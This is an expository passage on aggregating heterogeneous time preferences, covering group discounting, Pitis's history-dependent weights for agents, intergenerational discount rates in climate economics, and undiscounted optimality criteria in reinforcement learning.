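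The couple's average weight on a benefit is 1 today, 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.319 after three. The first day multiplies the weight by 0.65, the second by 0.68 and the third by 0.72. This daily factor approaches 0.8 because Constantine's weights shrink faster and soon hardly affect the average. Jackson and Yariv prove that such a weighted sum is always present-biased if people value each day's consumption alike and at least two people with nonzero weight in the sum have different discount factors. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's average weight on a benefit t days away is exactly 1/(1+t). Jackson and Yariv trace the problem that a mixed society has no obvious constant discount rate to the economists Marglin (1963) and Feldstein (1964).

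The same averaging produced hyperbolic weights for an agent with an unknown hazard, but that agent could keep to its plans because it learned about the hazard by surviving. The couple learns nothing by waiting. If both partners' preferences count equally again the next day, the hyperbolic curve restarts from that day, and the couple may no longer want to follow its earlier plan.

Jackson and Yariv warn that averaging can also mislead researchers by making a population look present-biased when nobody in it is. Thaler's median answers avoid this problem because, if everyone discounted exponentially and valued money alike, the median answer at every delay would come from the same person.

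### Work and play

The group can also consist of one person's competing goals. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

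| Plan | Play total | Work total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Today, play adds 0.5 and work adds 0.3. Tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 today and tomorrow's work is worth 0.27, so the best plan is to play once and then work. But an agent that replans each day faces the same numbers every time, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

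A sophisticated agent, which foresees this, will also play for ever unless its later choices depend on its earlier ones. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so playing now adds 0.2 whatever the agent expects to do later. But suppose the agent will work only as long as it has never played. Playing once would then lead to playing for ever, which is worth 1.00 instead of 3.00, so the agent keeps working.

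### Why no single discount factor works

Pitis shows that choosing better weights would not solve the problem. He requires the members and the group to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, as in his earlier work on a single agent. He also requires Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. The method of combining preferences must work for any combination of members' preferences (unrestricted domain), and each member must be able to affect the result.

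By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference imply that the group's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' values, with the same weights $w_i$ in every state. Because the group and each member are dynamically consistent, their values each satisfy a Bellman equation whose discount factor may depend on the state and action, as described earlier. For one particular action, we write the two members' factors as $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and the group's as $\gamma_\Sigma$.

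Now compare two policies that the group could follow after this action. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which member $i$ prefers the first policy, judged just after the action. Judged just before it, the difference is $\gamma_i\Delta_i$, because the immediate reward is the same either way. We can calculate the group's difference before the action by discounting for each member and then adding, or by adding first and then applying the group's factor. The two answers must agree:

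$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

If only member 1 is indifferent between the policies, then $\Delta_1 = 0$ and the equation gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$. If only member 2 is indifferent, it gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$. Unrestricted domain and lotteries over policies guarantee that both cases can arise, so the group can satisfy all the conditions only if its members have the same discount factor.

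Both pairs can be built from work and play. Playing once and then working has a play total of 0.5 and a work total of 2.7. A fair coin toss between playing for ever and working for ever has expected totals of 0.5 and 1.5. These prospects differ only in work, by 1.2. Viewed from one step earlier, the difference is worth 1.08, so the group's factor must be 0.9. A lottery with a 10% chance of playing for ever and a 90% chance of working for ever has expected totals of 0.1 and 2.7. It differs from playing once and then working only in play, by 0.4. Viewed from one step earlier, that difference is worth 0.2, so the group's factor must be 0.5.

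Letting the discount factor depend on the state does not avoid this result, because the argument concerns a single action in a single state. The factor may vary between states, but all members must have the same factor in each state.

### Weights that shift towards the patient

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, member $i$'s weight changes from $w_i$ to

$$w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

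With these new weights on the right-hand side, the equation above always holds. In the example, take $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$ and start with equal weights of 1. After one step the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play then scores 0.25 and work scores 0.27, so the agent starts working, as planned.

The agent's state needs one extra number per member to record the accumulated change in that member's weight. If all the factors are constant, a clock is enough. In either case the combined reward is not Markov in the original state, since the same hour of play earns less on the second day than on the first. Changing $\gamma_\Sigma$ rescales all the weights equally and does not affect what the agent does here. Pitis leaves open how to choose it and calls this a normative question.

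Economists reached similar conclusions. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that if social preferences satisfy the Pareto principle, do not depend on history and are time consistent, they must be a linear combination of additive individual utilities. Such preferences are stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reports that if utility weights change over time, they must follow a specific rule for a group with different discount factors to be time consistent.

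Work, the most patient member, soon dominates the updated weights, with 99.7% of the total after ten steps. Moghimi and colleagues used the same formula for an agent that learns from surviving, but here nothing has happened to make work more important. Its weight grows only because the agent's preferences at the first step gave less weight to later play.

Consistency therefore binds all later periods to the first period's judgement. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and suggests that it is almost the definition of dynamic consistency. Giving every later period's preferences some positive weight would not help much with infinitely many periods, because some finite number of them would still have nearly all the weight.

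### What the impatient get in return

*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a group that divides an income among its members at every date. An efficient division gives impatient people a larger share early on and patient people a larger share later. The group's discount rate at any date is a mean of the members' rates, weighted by each member's tolerance for fluctuations in consumption. This tolerance usually rises with how much a member consumes, so the group's rate falls as patient members come to consume more. Impatient members may have little reason to complain about losing influence over the rate if they receive more at the start.

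In one example, a group has two members who discount at 20% and 5% a year, and neither minds uneven consumption much. The group's rate starts at almost exactly 20%. By the paper's formula, it falls to about 18% after eight years and 6% after eleven. In another example, discount rates in a large population vary around a mean of 5%. The group's rate starts at 7.5%, above the mean because the impatient consume most at first, and falls to 5% after twenty years and about 2% after a hundred.

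Gollier and Zeckhauser assume members can commit to the division at the start. The person who discounts at 20% might want a new division in year eleven, but they agreed to the old one and have already had their larger share. If the group instead gave everyone equal weight again, the patient member would lose what they had been waiting for.

This kind of compensation is harder when members share the same consumption, such as a public park. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, treats private and common consumption separately. With common consumption, the group can compensate an impatient member only by choosing what that member prefers in the early periods. In the work and play example, this means a single step of play.

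Voting does not solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1, and three streams of common consumption over three periods. With specific amounts filled in, the streams could be:

| Stream | Voter with factor 0 | Voter with factor 0.5 | Voter with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
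| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B and A beats C, so the majority has no consistent ranking. The voters with the highest and lowest discount factors can agree against the one in the middle, because the streams differ in how much arrives immediately, how much arrives in total and how evenly it is spread. The middle voter therefore doesn't always decide the result, unlike the median voter when people vote on a single quantity such as a tax rate.

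### Choosing for others in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people make such decisions for others. According to their earlier working paper, 60 participants chose payments for groups of three. The experimenters assigned discount factors to the group members and reduced later payments accordingly, so no one had to wait. A member with a factor of 0.9, for example, received 90% of a payment scheduled one period later.

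In one choice, the three members would receive either 105, 105 and 80 or 32, 144 and 80. The first two amounts in each option are the present values of 105 now or 160 a period later, for a first member with a discount factor of 0.2 and a second with 0.9. The third member's payment is always 80. Delaying both options by one period changed the amounts to 21, 95 and 80 or 6, 130 and 80. Someone who maximises the total would pick the earlier payment in the first choice (290 against 256) and the later one in the second (216 against 196). More than a third of participants made this switch.

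Over three such pairs of choices, three quarters of participants were present-biased and only one participant was consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also put some weight on equality.

Most participants saw only the final payments, without any dates, although a control group that saw the delayed payments and discount factors chose in much the same way. The experiment therefore measures how people trade off one person's payment against another's. No participant made a plan and later had the chance to abandon it, so their choices imply inconsistency over time only if they would make the same trade-off afresh at each date.

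### Letting old weights fade

Pitis proposes a compromise between keeping the first period's plan for ever and replanning at every step. In historical discounting, each new weight is a mixture of the inherited weight and a fresh one:

$$y_i \;\leftarrow\; \eta\,\Big[\,y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}\Big] + (1-\eta)\,w_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is member $i$'s current weight, $w_i$ is the weight they would get if the group started again today, and η lies between 0 and 1. The agent is fully consistent when η = 1 and starts again at every step when η = 0.

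In the original example, if $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9 and η is above 0.9, the agent plays once and then works forever. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays a few more times first, and if η is below 0.6, it always plays. The weight on play no longer approaches zero. With η = 0.95, it levels off at about a tenth of the weight on work.

Pitis also tests an agent whose preferences change over the first ten steps. It gradually stops caring about constant play and starts to value occasional play, at most once every ten steps. The last column of the table gives the value of the resulting behaviour under the agent's preferences at the first step.

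| η | What the agent does | Value by the first step's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing as measured by its first-step preferences, and it still adopts its new preferences in the end. This works because the first-step preferences give little weight to anything more than fifty steps away. With discount factors closer to 1, the agent would lose more by its first-step preferences when it switched to the later ones.

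This approach gives up strict consistency, so an agent with η below 1 may still revise its plans without learning anything new, and could want to commit itself in advance. The designer also has to choose η, because the axioms do not determine it. The value of $\gamma_\Sigma$ now matters too, because it sets the size of the inherited weights relative to the fresh ones.

### Giving up one of the conditions

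A group could be consistent by giving up the Pareto condition, for example by applying a compromise discount factor of 0.7 to everyone's utility. Suppose its two members have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and they can change a shared stream of benefits by +48 now, −140 at the next step and +100 at the step after. The change is worth $48 - 140\gamma + 100\gamma^2$, which is +3 for both members but −1 at the compromise factor, so the group would reject a change that both members want.

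Jackson and Yariv use this kind of example to prove the main theorem of *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), that if a group utility function is consistent and respects unanimity, it must follow a single member. Their working paper defines consistency to include stationarity, so the theorem does not rule out Pitis's shifting weights, which keep the group to its plans but are not stationary.

Each member gains by their own standards, even though they agree for opposite reasons, one wanting the early 48 and the other the late 100. This differs from agreement that rests only on conflicting beliefs about the facts, which might deserve little respect because at least one member would be mistaken. The case for overruling the two members is better if their impatience is itself a mistake, which depends on the evidence discussed earlier.

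The conflict can also disappear if the choices are simple enough. Jackson and Yariv point out that a group can use its average discount factor without overruling a unanimous preference when each option is a single payment at a known date. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers prizes that arrive at uncertain dates. Applying one discount rate to the whole group can still overrule a unanimous preference in this case, but the group can instead find, for each person, the certain date they consider as good as the uncertain one, and average those dates. Postponing everything by a year adds a year to each average, so the ranking stays the same. However, a group that ranks options this way does not in general maximise expected utility.

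Another option is to impose one discount factor on everyone. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference, similar to the shared probabilities that Harsanyi's theorem assumes, but leaves it for future work. Any shared factor restores consistency, but it may change what the group should do. If work and play have the same factor, play earns more at every step, so playing for ever becomes the best policy. Playing for ever looked like a failure only because the agent discounted play more heavily than work.

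A shared discount factor is easier to defend when people face different risks but have the same attitude to time. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he can. The couple could agree on one discount factor and include in the state which of them is still alive. If their plan gives equal weight to each living spouse, neither loses influence while both are alive, so they have no reason to abandon it. The impossibility result therefore matters most for differences that remain after a designer accounts for mortality and other risks.

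The last possibility is to accept inconsistency and limit the damage. A group that expects to change its mind can commit money in advance or require a large majority to reopen a decision. How far it should bind itself may depend on who its members are. Constantine and Patience can reasonably hold each other to a bargain they both made, but a city council has less right to bind people who move in or are born later, because they never agreed to the original weights and may have received none of the early benefits.

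## What a constant discount does to future generations

People who will live centuries from now have no say in today's decisions, so whoever chooses the discount factor decides how much their lives count. Suppose a cheaper way of storing radioactive waste would free enough money to save one life now, but the waste will leak in 500 years. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a death 500 years away has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. One life now outweighs about 150 lives at the time of the leak, or about four million if the factor is 0.97.

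In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit notes how widely people accept that policymakers may care less about remote effects. One of his examples is deaths from escaped radiation. The moral question is whether pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later, is justified. This is separate from discounting later welfare because it may never arrive or because later people may be richer.

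### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

Governments usually compare costs and benefits in money. If people in the future are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for us, which is a reason to discount dollars even if everyone's welfare counts equally. The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, combines this reason with pure time preference:

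$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate for goods and δ is the rate of pure time preference, which applies to welfare. Consumption per person grows at rate $g$, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit they get from another dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

To derive the rule, suppose an extra dollar does an amount of good proportional to $c^{-\eta}$ for a person who consumes $c$. After $t$ years of growth at rate $g$, consumption is $e^{gt}$ times as high, so the dollar does $e^{-\eta g t}$ times as much good. Discounting that good at rate δ multiplies it by $e^{-\delta t}$, for a combined factor of $e^{-(\delta+\eta g)t}$.

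Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* describes one way to choose η, a thought experiment from Anthony Atkinson. Money is transferred from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, but some of it is lost on the way. A person who approves of the transfer until 60% is lost is committed to an η of 1, and a person who approves until 84% is lost is committed to an η of 2.

The best-known dispute over these numbers is between Nicholas Stern, who wrote the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, and the American economist William Nordhaus. The table uses the values Greaves gives for each.

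| | δ | η | g | r | Most we should pay now to prevent \$1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | \$247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | \$6,700 |

(*Discounting disentangled*, a 2018 paper by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, gives Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%.) Pure time preference (δ) accounts for 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and kept his other values, his rate would still have been 4.1%. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how rich future people will be and how much that matters.

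The rule can also give a negative rate. If consumption fell by 1% a year, Nordhaus's δ and η would give $r$ = 1 − 2 = −1%, so an extra dollar in the future would be worth more than a dollar today.

In reinforcement learning, the meaning of γ depends on whether the reward represents consumption or welfare. If it represents consumption, γ must include both terms of the Ramsey rule, which gives $e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.951 per year, with Nordhaus's values. If the reward represents welfare, γ includes only δ, and the same values give 0.990. A designer who rewards welfare but takes γ from a discount rate for consumption counts growing wealth twice, because the welfare reward already rises more slowly as people get richer.

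A constant γ on goods also assumes constant growth. The Ramsey rule is meant for small projects that leave the growth path almost unchanged, but an agent that managed a whole economy would alter growth, so the right discount factor for goods would depend on the agent's actions. Rewarding the agent for welfare instead of goods avoids this problem, and γ then represents only pure time preference.

### The case for counting welfare equally

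The basic argument for δ = 0 is impartiality. Greaves finds it in Henry Sidgwick's nineteenth-century ethics, Ramsey's 1928 article on saving and the work of many later economists. If someone's circumstances and what she deserves stay the same, the value of curing her headache does not seem to depend on the year. This will not persuade someone who feels that the year matters, but there are other arguments.

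Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that pure time preference conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In Greaves's presentation of the argument, a woman called Sarah could live in this century or the next. Suppose her lifetime welfare would be 80 if she lived now and 81 if she lived a century later, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is better for her, but with γ = 0.99 per year its discounted value is only about 30. Few real choices are like this, though deciding when to use a frozen embryo might come close. A defender of discounting could limit the Pareto principle to people who would live at the same time in every outcome being compared, but would need to justify that limit.

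If the same exponential curve extends back into the past, a death in 1526 was as bad as about 150 deaths today, which seems absurd. Discounting only the future and giving the past full weight avoids this but leads to regret. Greaves's example is Ben, who discounts future pleasure by 60% a day and can choose on Monday between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. One on Tuesday is worth 0.4 to him and two on Wednesday are worth 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, so he chooses Tuesday. On Wednesday he gives both days full weight and wishes he had chosen two.

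Ben discounts exponentially, so his preferences about future days stay consistent. On Tuesday he still prefers the single doughnut, and he never abandons a plan. But he knows on Monday that he will regret his choice. Greaves considers this arguably less serious than knowing that one will back out of a plan. It is still awkward for a government that wants to justify its choices to later generations, who will have no reason to share its discount.

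### Extinction and sacrifice

Stern agreed that welfare should count equally and used his δ of 0.1% to allow for the risk that humanity will die out. A risk of that size leaves about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 61% chance of surviving 500 years. This is the termination reading of the discount factor, not pure time preference, because the welfare of people in 500 years counts fully if they exist. It justifies a much higher rate only if the danger is much greater. At 1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. A constant factor is also unsuitable for judging policies that change the risk, such as protection against pandemics.

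Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero δ demands too much of people alive now. He calculated that, under some plausible-looking assumptions, they would have to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations. A simple model shows how such figures arise. Suppose that all income is a return $r$ on capital and that people save a fraction $s$ of it. Capital and consumption then both grow at $g = sr$, and the Ramsey rule gives

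$$s = \frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}.$$

With δ = 0, the required savings rate is $1/\eta$, so people would have to save two thirds of their income if η were 1.5. With Stern's δ and η and a return of 5%, they would have to save 98%.

Raising δ is an inefficient way to reduce this burden. With η = 1.5 and a return of 5%, a δ of 1% lowers the saving rate only to 53%, and lowering it to 25% requires a δ of about 3.1%. With δ = 0, an η of 4 also gives a saving rate of 25%. Greaves reports that some economists respond to Arrow by raising η. Others assume more technical progress, which makes later generations richer without as much saving.

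A higher η also fits the complaint better than a higher δ does, because the complaint is that it seems unfair for people today to give up so much for people who will be richer anyway. If later generations turned out to be poorer, a high η would imply larger sacrifices for them, while a high δ would still reduce the weight on their welfare.

### Partiality between generations

Parents may put their own children before strangers, and perhaps each generation may favour those who come soon after it. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, calls this discounting for kinship. In a talk of the same name, Mogensen traces the idea to Arrow and to Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn, and quotes Stern's view that no other ethical argument for a positive δ "has some traction".

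Cowen and Derek Parfit replied in 1992 that this confuses what is valuable with what people must do. Someone who buys a present for a daughter instead of giving the money to charity need not think that a stranger's welfare is worth less. We can therefore value all welfare equally and still allow people to favour those close to them. According to Greaves, a defender of partiality might answer that the discounted sum is meant to show which action is most advisable, not to measure impartial value. Critics doubt that a single discounted sum can sensibly represent this view.

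Their doubt seems justified for a constant rate. With γ = 0.99, someone living 1,000 years from now counts about 1/150 as much as someone living 500 years from now. Both are strangers to us, and it is hard to see why we would be so much closer to one than to the other. If the discount reflects kinship, the weight we give to later people should fall over a few generations and then level off.

Partiality also justifies withholding help more easily than causing harm. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not poison someone else's child to save money for her own. One philosopher surveyed in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction, choosing a δ of 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5% for all other effects.

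Mogensen argues that the apparent limits of discounting for kinship largely disappear for decisions that concern the whole global community, and gives climate change as an example. But if climate change is a harm that present people inflict on later ones, partiality may be a weak excuse for it even if the whole present generation decides.

### Actual preferences and market returns

Nordhaus took his discount rate from observed behaviour instead of an ethical theory. One democratic argument for doing so is that people discount their own future welfare, and a government should respect its citizens' preferences. This argument is hard to apply because people's discount rates vary widely with the delay and the amount, and some of their apparent impatience may be error.

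A further reply is that a preference about one's own life does not settle how to treat other people. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) accepts that a person's wish to have something sooner may be as legitimate as any other preference, such as wanting the Knicks basketball team to win, and that satisfying it makes that person better off. But a policy that helps one person now at the expense of another in 500 years involves no one's preference about when a benefit comes in their own life. Citizens may also want their government to favour the present, but that is a wish about how to treat others, and future people cannot vote against it.

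Market returns matter when choosing between investments, but they give no reason to value future people's welfare less. Suppose a climate project earns 3% a year and another investment earns 5%. After a century, \$1,000 in the project has become about \$19,000 and \$1,000 in the other investment about \$132,000, so future people would be better off with the second. As Greaves explains, the project can still be better than spending the money today, which is the comparison the Ramsey rule addresses. The market return is relevant to the choice between investments only if someone will actually keep the money invested for the people who would otherwise bear the climate damage.

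### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues identified 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 180 of them recommended a value for δ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Answers ranged from 0 to 8%, and 38% of respondents chose 0.1% or less. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had described a broad consensus for a value at or near zero, which these results do not support.

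Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on the subject. Only 14 gave a value for δ, with a median of 0.075%. At that rate, one life now counts as much as about 1.5 lives in 500 years. At the economists' median, it counts as much as about 12, and at their mean about 245. The philosophers' median is only a rough guide because so few gave a value, and those who objected most to the framework may have been least willing to give one.

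The two groups agreed much more closely on the discount rate for goods. The median recommended rate was 2% among economists and 2.4% among philosophers, and both means were 2.27%. Individual economists recommended rates from 0 to 10%, but more than three quarters found 2% acceptable. The philosophers' higher median η (1.25, against 1 for economists) offset their lower δ. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, they found in both cases that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 did about \$220 of damage. So people who disagree about the moral question can still recommend nearly the same policy, at least while they expect growth to continue.

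Most of the economists did not follow the Ramsey rule. On average, they recommended a rate 1.2 percentage points lower than the one their own values for δ, η and $g$ implied. Many said the rule leaves out uncertainty, and those who mentioned uncertainty recommended lower rates than those who did not.

### When the discount rate is uncertain

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that we should use lower discount rates for more distant years because future returns on capital are uncertain. His main point is that we should average the discount factors instead of the rates. The table assumes the rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability.

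| | 10 years away | 200 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at 1% | 0.905 | 0.135 |
| Weight at 5% | 0.607 | 0.00005 |
| Average weight | 0.756 | 0.068 |
| Constant rate that gives the average weight | 2.80% | 1.35% |

At 200 years, almost all of the average comes from the 1% case, because the weight in the 5% case is nearly zero. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate approaches 1%. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give a weight of 0.0025 at 200 years, about 27 times too small. The same averaging turned an unknown hazard into a hyperbolic curve.

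The equivalent rate falls over time only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate were randomly set to 1% or 5% each year, high and low rates would tend to balance out over time, and the equivalent rate would stay at about 2.98%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how much persistent uncertainty raises the value of distant benefits.

Christian Gollier pointed out that a similar calculation gives the opposite answer. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to about \$7 at 1% and \$22,000 at 5%. The average is about \$11,000, equivalent to a constant rate of 4.65%, and this rate rises towards 5% over longer periods. Greaves resolves the conflict using expected welfare. Averaging present values is correct if an extra dollar today does the same amount of good in both scenarios, and averaging future values is correct if an extra dollar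 in 200 years does. In general neither condition holds, so the answer depends on how rich people are in each scenario. If the high return comes with rapid growth, people in that scenario will be rich and the \$22,000 will do them relatively little good, which favours Weitzman's conclusion.

Some governments have adopted declining rates. Freeman, Groom and Pizer discuss the schedules that Britain and France were using in 2014, and Nesje and colleagues reported in 2023 that the US Environmental Protection Agency had used a rate that started at 2% and declined. Officials who restart such a schedule every year may reverse their own plans, as with hyperbolic weights. They avoid this problem if they tie the schedule to calendar years or change it only when they learn something about returns.

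Weitzman's argument concerns goods, but someone unsure about δ could average discount factors in the same way. A person who thinks δ is equally likely to be 0 or 1% would give distant welfare a weight of $0.5 + 0.5 \times e^{-0.01t}$, which never falls below a half. This way of averaging moral views is disputed, but the example shows how much difference a serious possibility of δ = 0 could make.

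### Attitudes that a fixed γ cannot represent

A fixed γ can represent a constant risk of extinction or a constant rate of pure time preference, but not Weitzman's declining rate. The γ that matches the table at 10 years gives a weight of 0.004 at 200 years instead of the table's 0.068. A designer can include the date in the state and rescale the rewards, as described earlier, but γ then no longer describes how much the future counts.

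A single γ also cannot apply different rates to harms and benefits. An agent that discounted benefits at 1.5% and did not discount harms would add two totals with different discount factors, like the agent that chose between work and play. If it recalculated each year, it could abandon its plans.

Partiality that levels off raises two problems. Suppose the weight on a person born $t$ years from now is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.97^t$, so that people in the distant future still get at least a tenth of the weight of people alive today. The ratio of each year's weight to the previous year's starts at 0.973 and rises towards 1, so an agent that restarts this curve each year is time inconsistent. The weights also add up to infinity.

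Equal concern for everyone requires γ = 1, which is time consistent and works for any task with a fixed end, but over an endless future the totals may be infinite. Greaves reports Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small positive δ is enough to make them finite, so this difficulty cannot justify a rate of 1%. But a smaller δ only delays the conflict with equal concern. With γ = 0.999 per year, one life now outweighs a million lives after about 13,800 years, and with γ = 0.9999, after about 138,000 years.

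## Objectives that do not discount

An agent with γ = 1 gives all future steps equal weight and keeps to its plans. Bowling and colleagues express this equal weighting as a condition on gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two histories the agent will go through, and one of them begins with an extra step. The agent doesn't care which history has the extra step, even if it much prefers one history to the other.

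When rewards continue forever, their undiscounted total can be infinite. Totals then cannot rank a plan that earns 2 at every step above one that earns 1, because both are infinite. Several other methods compare endless reward streams without discounting, but each has a defect.

### Comparing endless streams

The simplest objective without discounting adds up the rewards to a fixed date and ignores the rest, but the choice of date can decide how two reward streams rank. Suppose stream A gives rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and stream B gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. A's total is higher by 1 after one step, B's is higher by 1 after two, and the order keeps alternating. A fixed end also makes the best action depend on the time left, as it did for the machine's operator with a fixed lifetime.

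The overtaking criterion doesn't need a date. It ranks stream $x$ above stream $y$ if

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t - y_t) > 0,$$

which means that $x$'s lead in the running total eventually stays above some positive number. A stream of 2s overtakes a stream of 1s because its lead keeps growing. The criterion does not rank A and B, and neither does the similar rule that Bowling and colleagues use to compare policies.

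Average reward, the long-run reward per step, treats A and B as equally good, since both average 1. For the machine from the first section, it gives 2 for running gently and 1 for running hard. Bowling and colleagues prove that the total reward of a policy with a higher average eventually becomes larger and stays larger. But a finite stretch of rewards, however bad, doesn't affect the average. An operator who leaves the good machine idle for a million steps and then runs it gently has the same average as one who starts at once.

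The average reward also can't rank policies in tasks that end. If the agent stays in a final state with zero reward, every policy averages zero. Dewanto and Gallagher send the agent from the final state back to the start, so that the average covers many episodes. In two test tasks, this matched the performance of maximising the total reward and reached it faster. But when episodes differ in length, the average can rank policies differently from the total. If restarting takes one step, an episode that earns 2 in one step averages 1 per step, while an episode that earns 3 in three steps averages 0.75.

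A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best in every state for every γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. Running the machine gently is Blackwell optimal, with a critical value of 0.5. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy, but the critical value differs between environments and is usually unknown.

In 1969 Arthur Veinott introduced a series of criteria that lead from average reward to Blackwell optimality. They rely on the fact that, for γ close to 1, the discounted value of a stationary policy is approximately

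$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma} + b,$$

where $g$ is its average reward and $b$, the bias, is the total amount it earns above or below that average. Leaving the good machine idle for one step and then running it gently has $g = 2$ and $b = -2$. Veinott calls a policy $\pi^*$ $n$-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} \frac{v_\gamma(\pi^*) - v_\gamma(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^n} \ge 0.$$

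With $n = -1$, this compares only the averages, so the idle step makes no difference. With $n = 0$, the bias breaks ties between averages, and starting at once is better by 2. With $n = 1$, the timing of rewards starts to matter. A policy that earns 2 immediately and then nothing has a higher discounted return than one that earns 1 now and 1 at the next step, by $2 - (1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma$. This difference goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the policies tie at $n = 0$. Dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives 1, so the first policy is better at $n = 1$. Setting $n$ equal to the number of states always gives Blackwell optimality.

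The table shows which stream each criterion ranks higher, applying the last two directly to streams of rewards.

| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Average reward | Veinott, n = 0 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … | First | First | First | First |
| 2, 2, 2, … | 0, 2, 2, … | First | Tie | First | First |
| 2, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 0, 0, … | Neither | Tie | Tie | First |
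| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | Neither | Tie | Tie | First |

The third row shows that Blackwell optimality still ranks earlier rewards higher, but only to break ties. A designer who wants to weight all dates equally should therefore stop at $n = 0$.

### Why equal treatment and Pareto clash

Economists have asked whether any rule could rank all endless streams impartially. Let $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots)$ list the utilities of successive generations. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, looks for a complete and transitive ranking that meets two conditions:

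- **Equal treatment.** Swapping the utilities of any two generations gives an equally good stream. It follows that reordering any finite number of generations makes no difference.
- **Pareto.** If at least one generation is better off in $x$ than in $y$ and none is worse off, $x$ is better. A weaker version applies only when every generation is better off.

Zame lists a rule with the same form as Blackwell optimality among those that treat generations equally. As he states it, the rule does not treat them equally, because it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, ….

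According to Zame, Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a ranking with both properties cannot be continuous, so arbitrarily small changes to the generations' utilities can overturn a strict preference. Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that, even without requiring continuity, no function can give every stream a numerical score that respects both properties.

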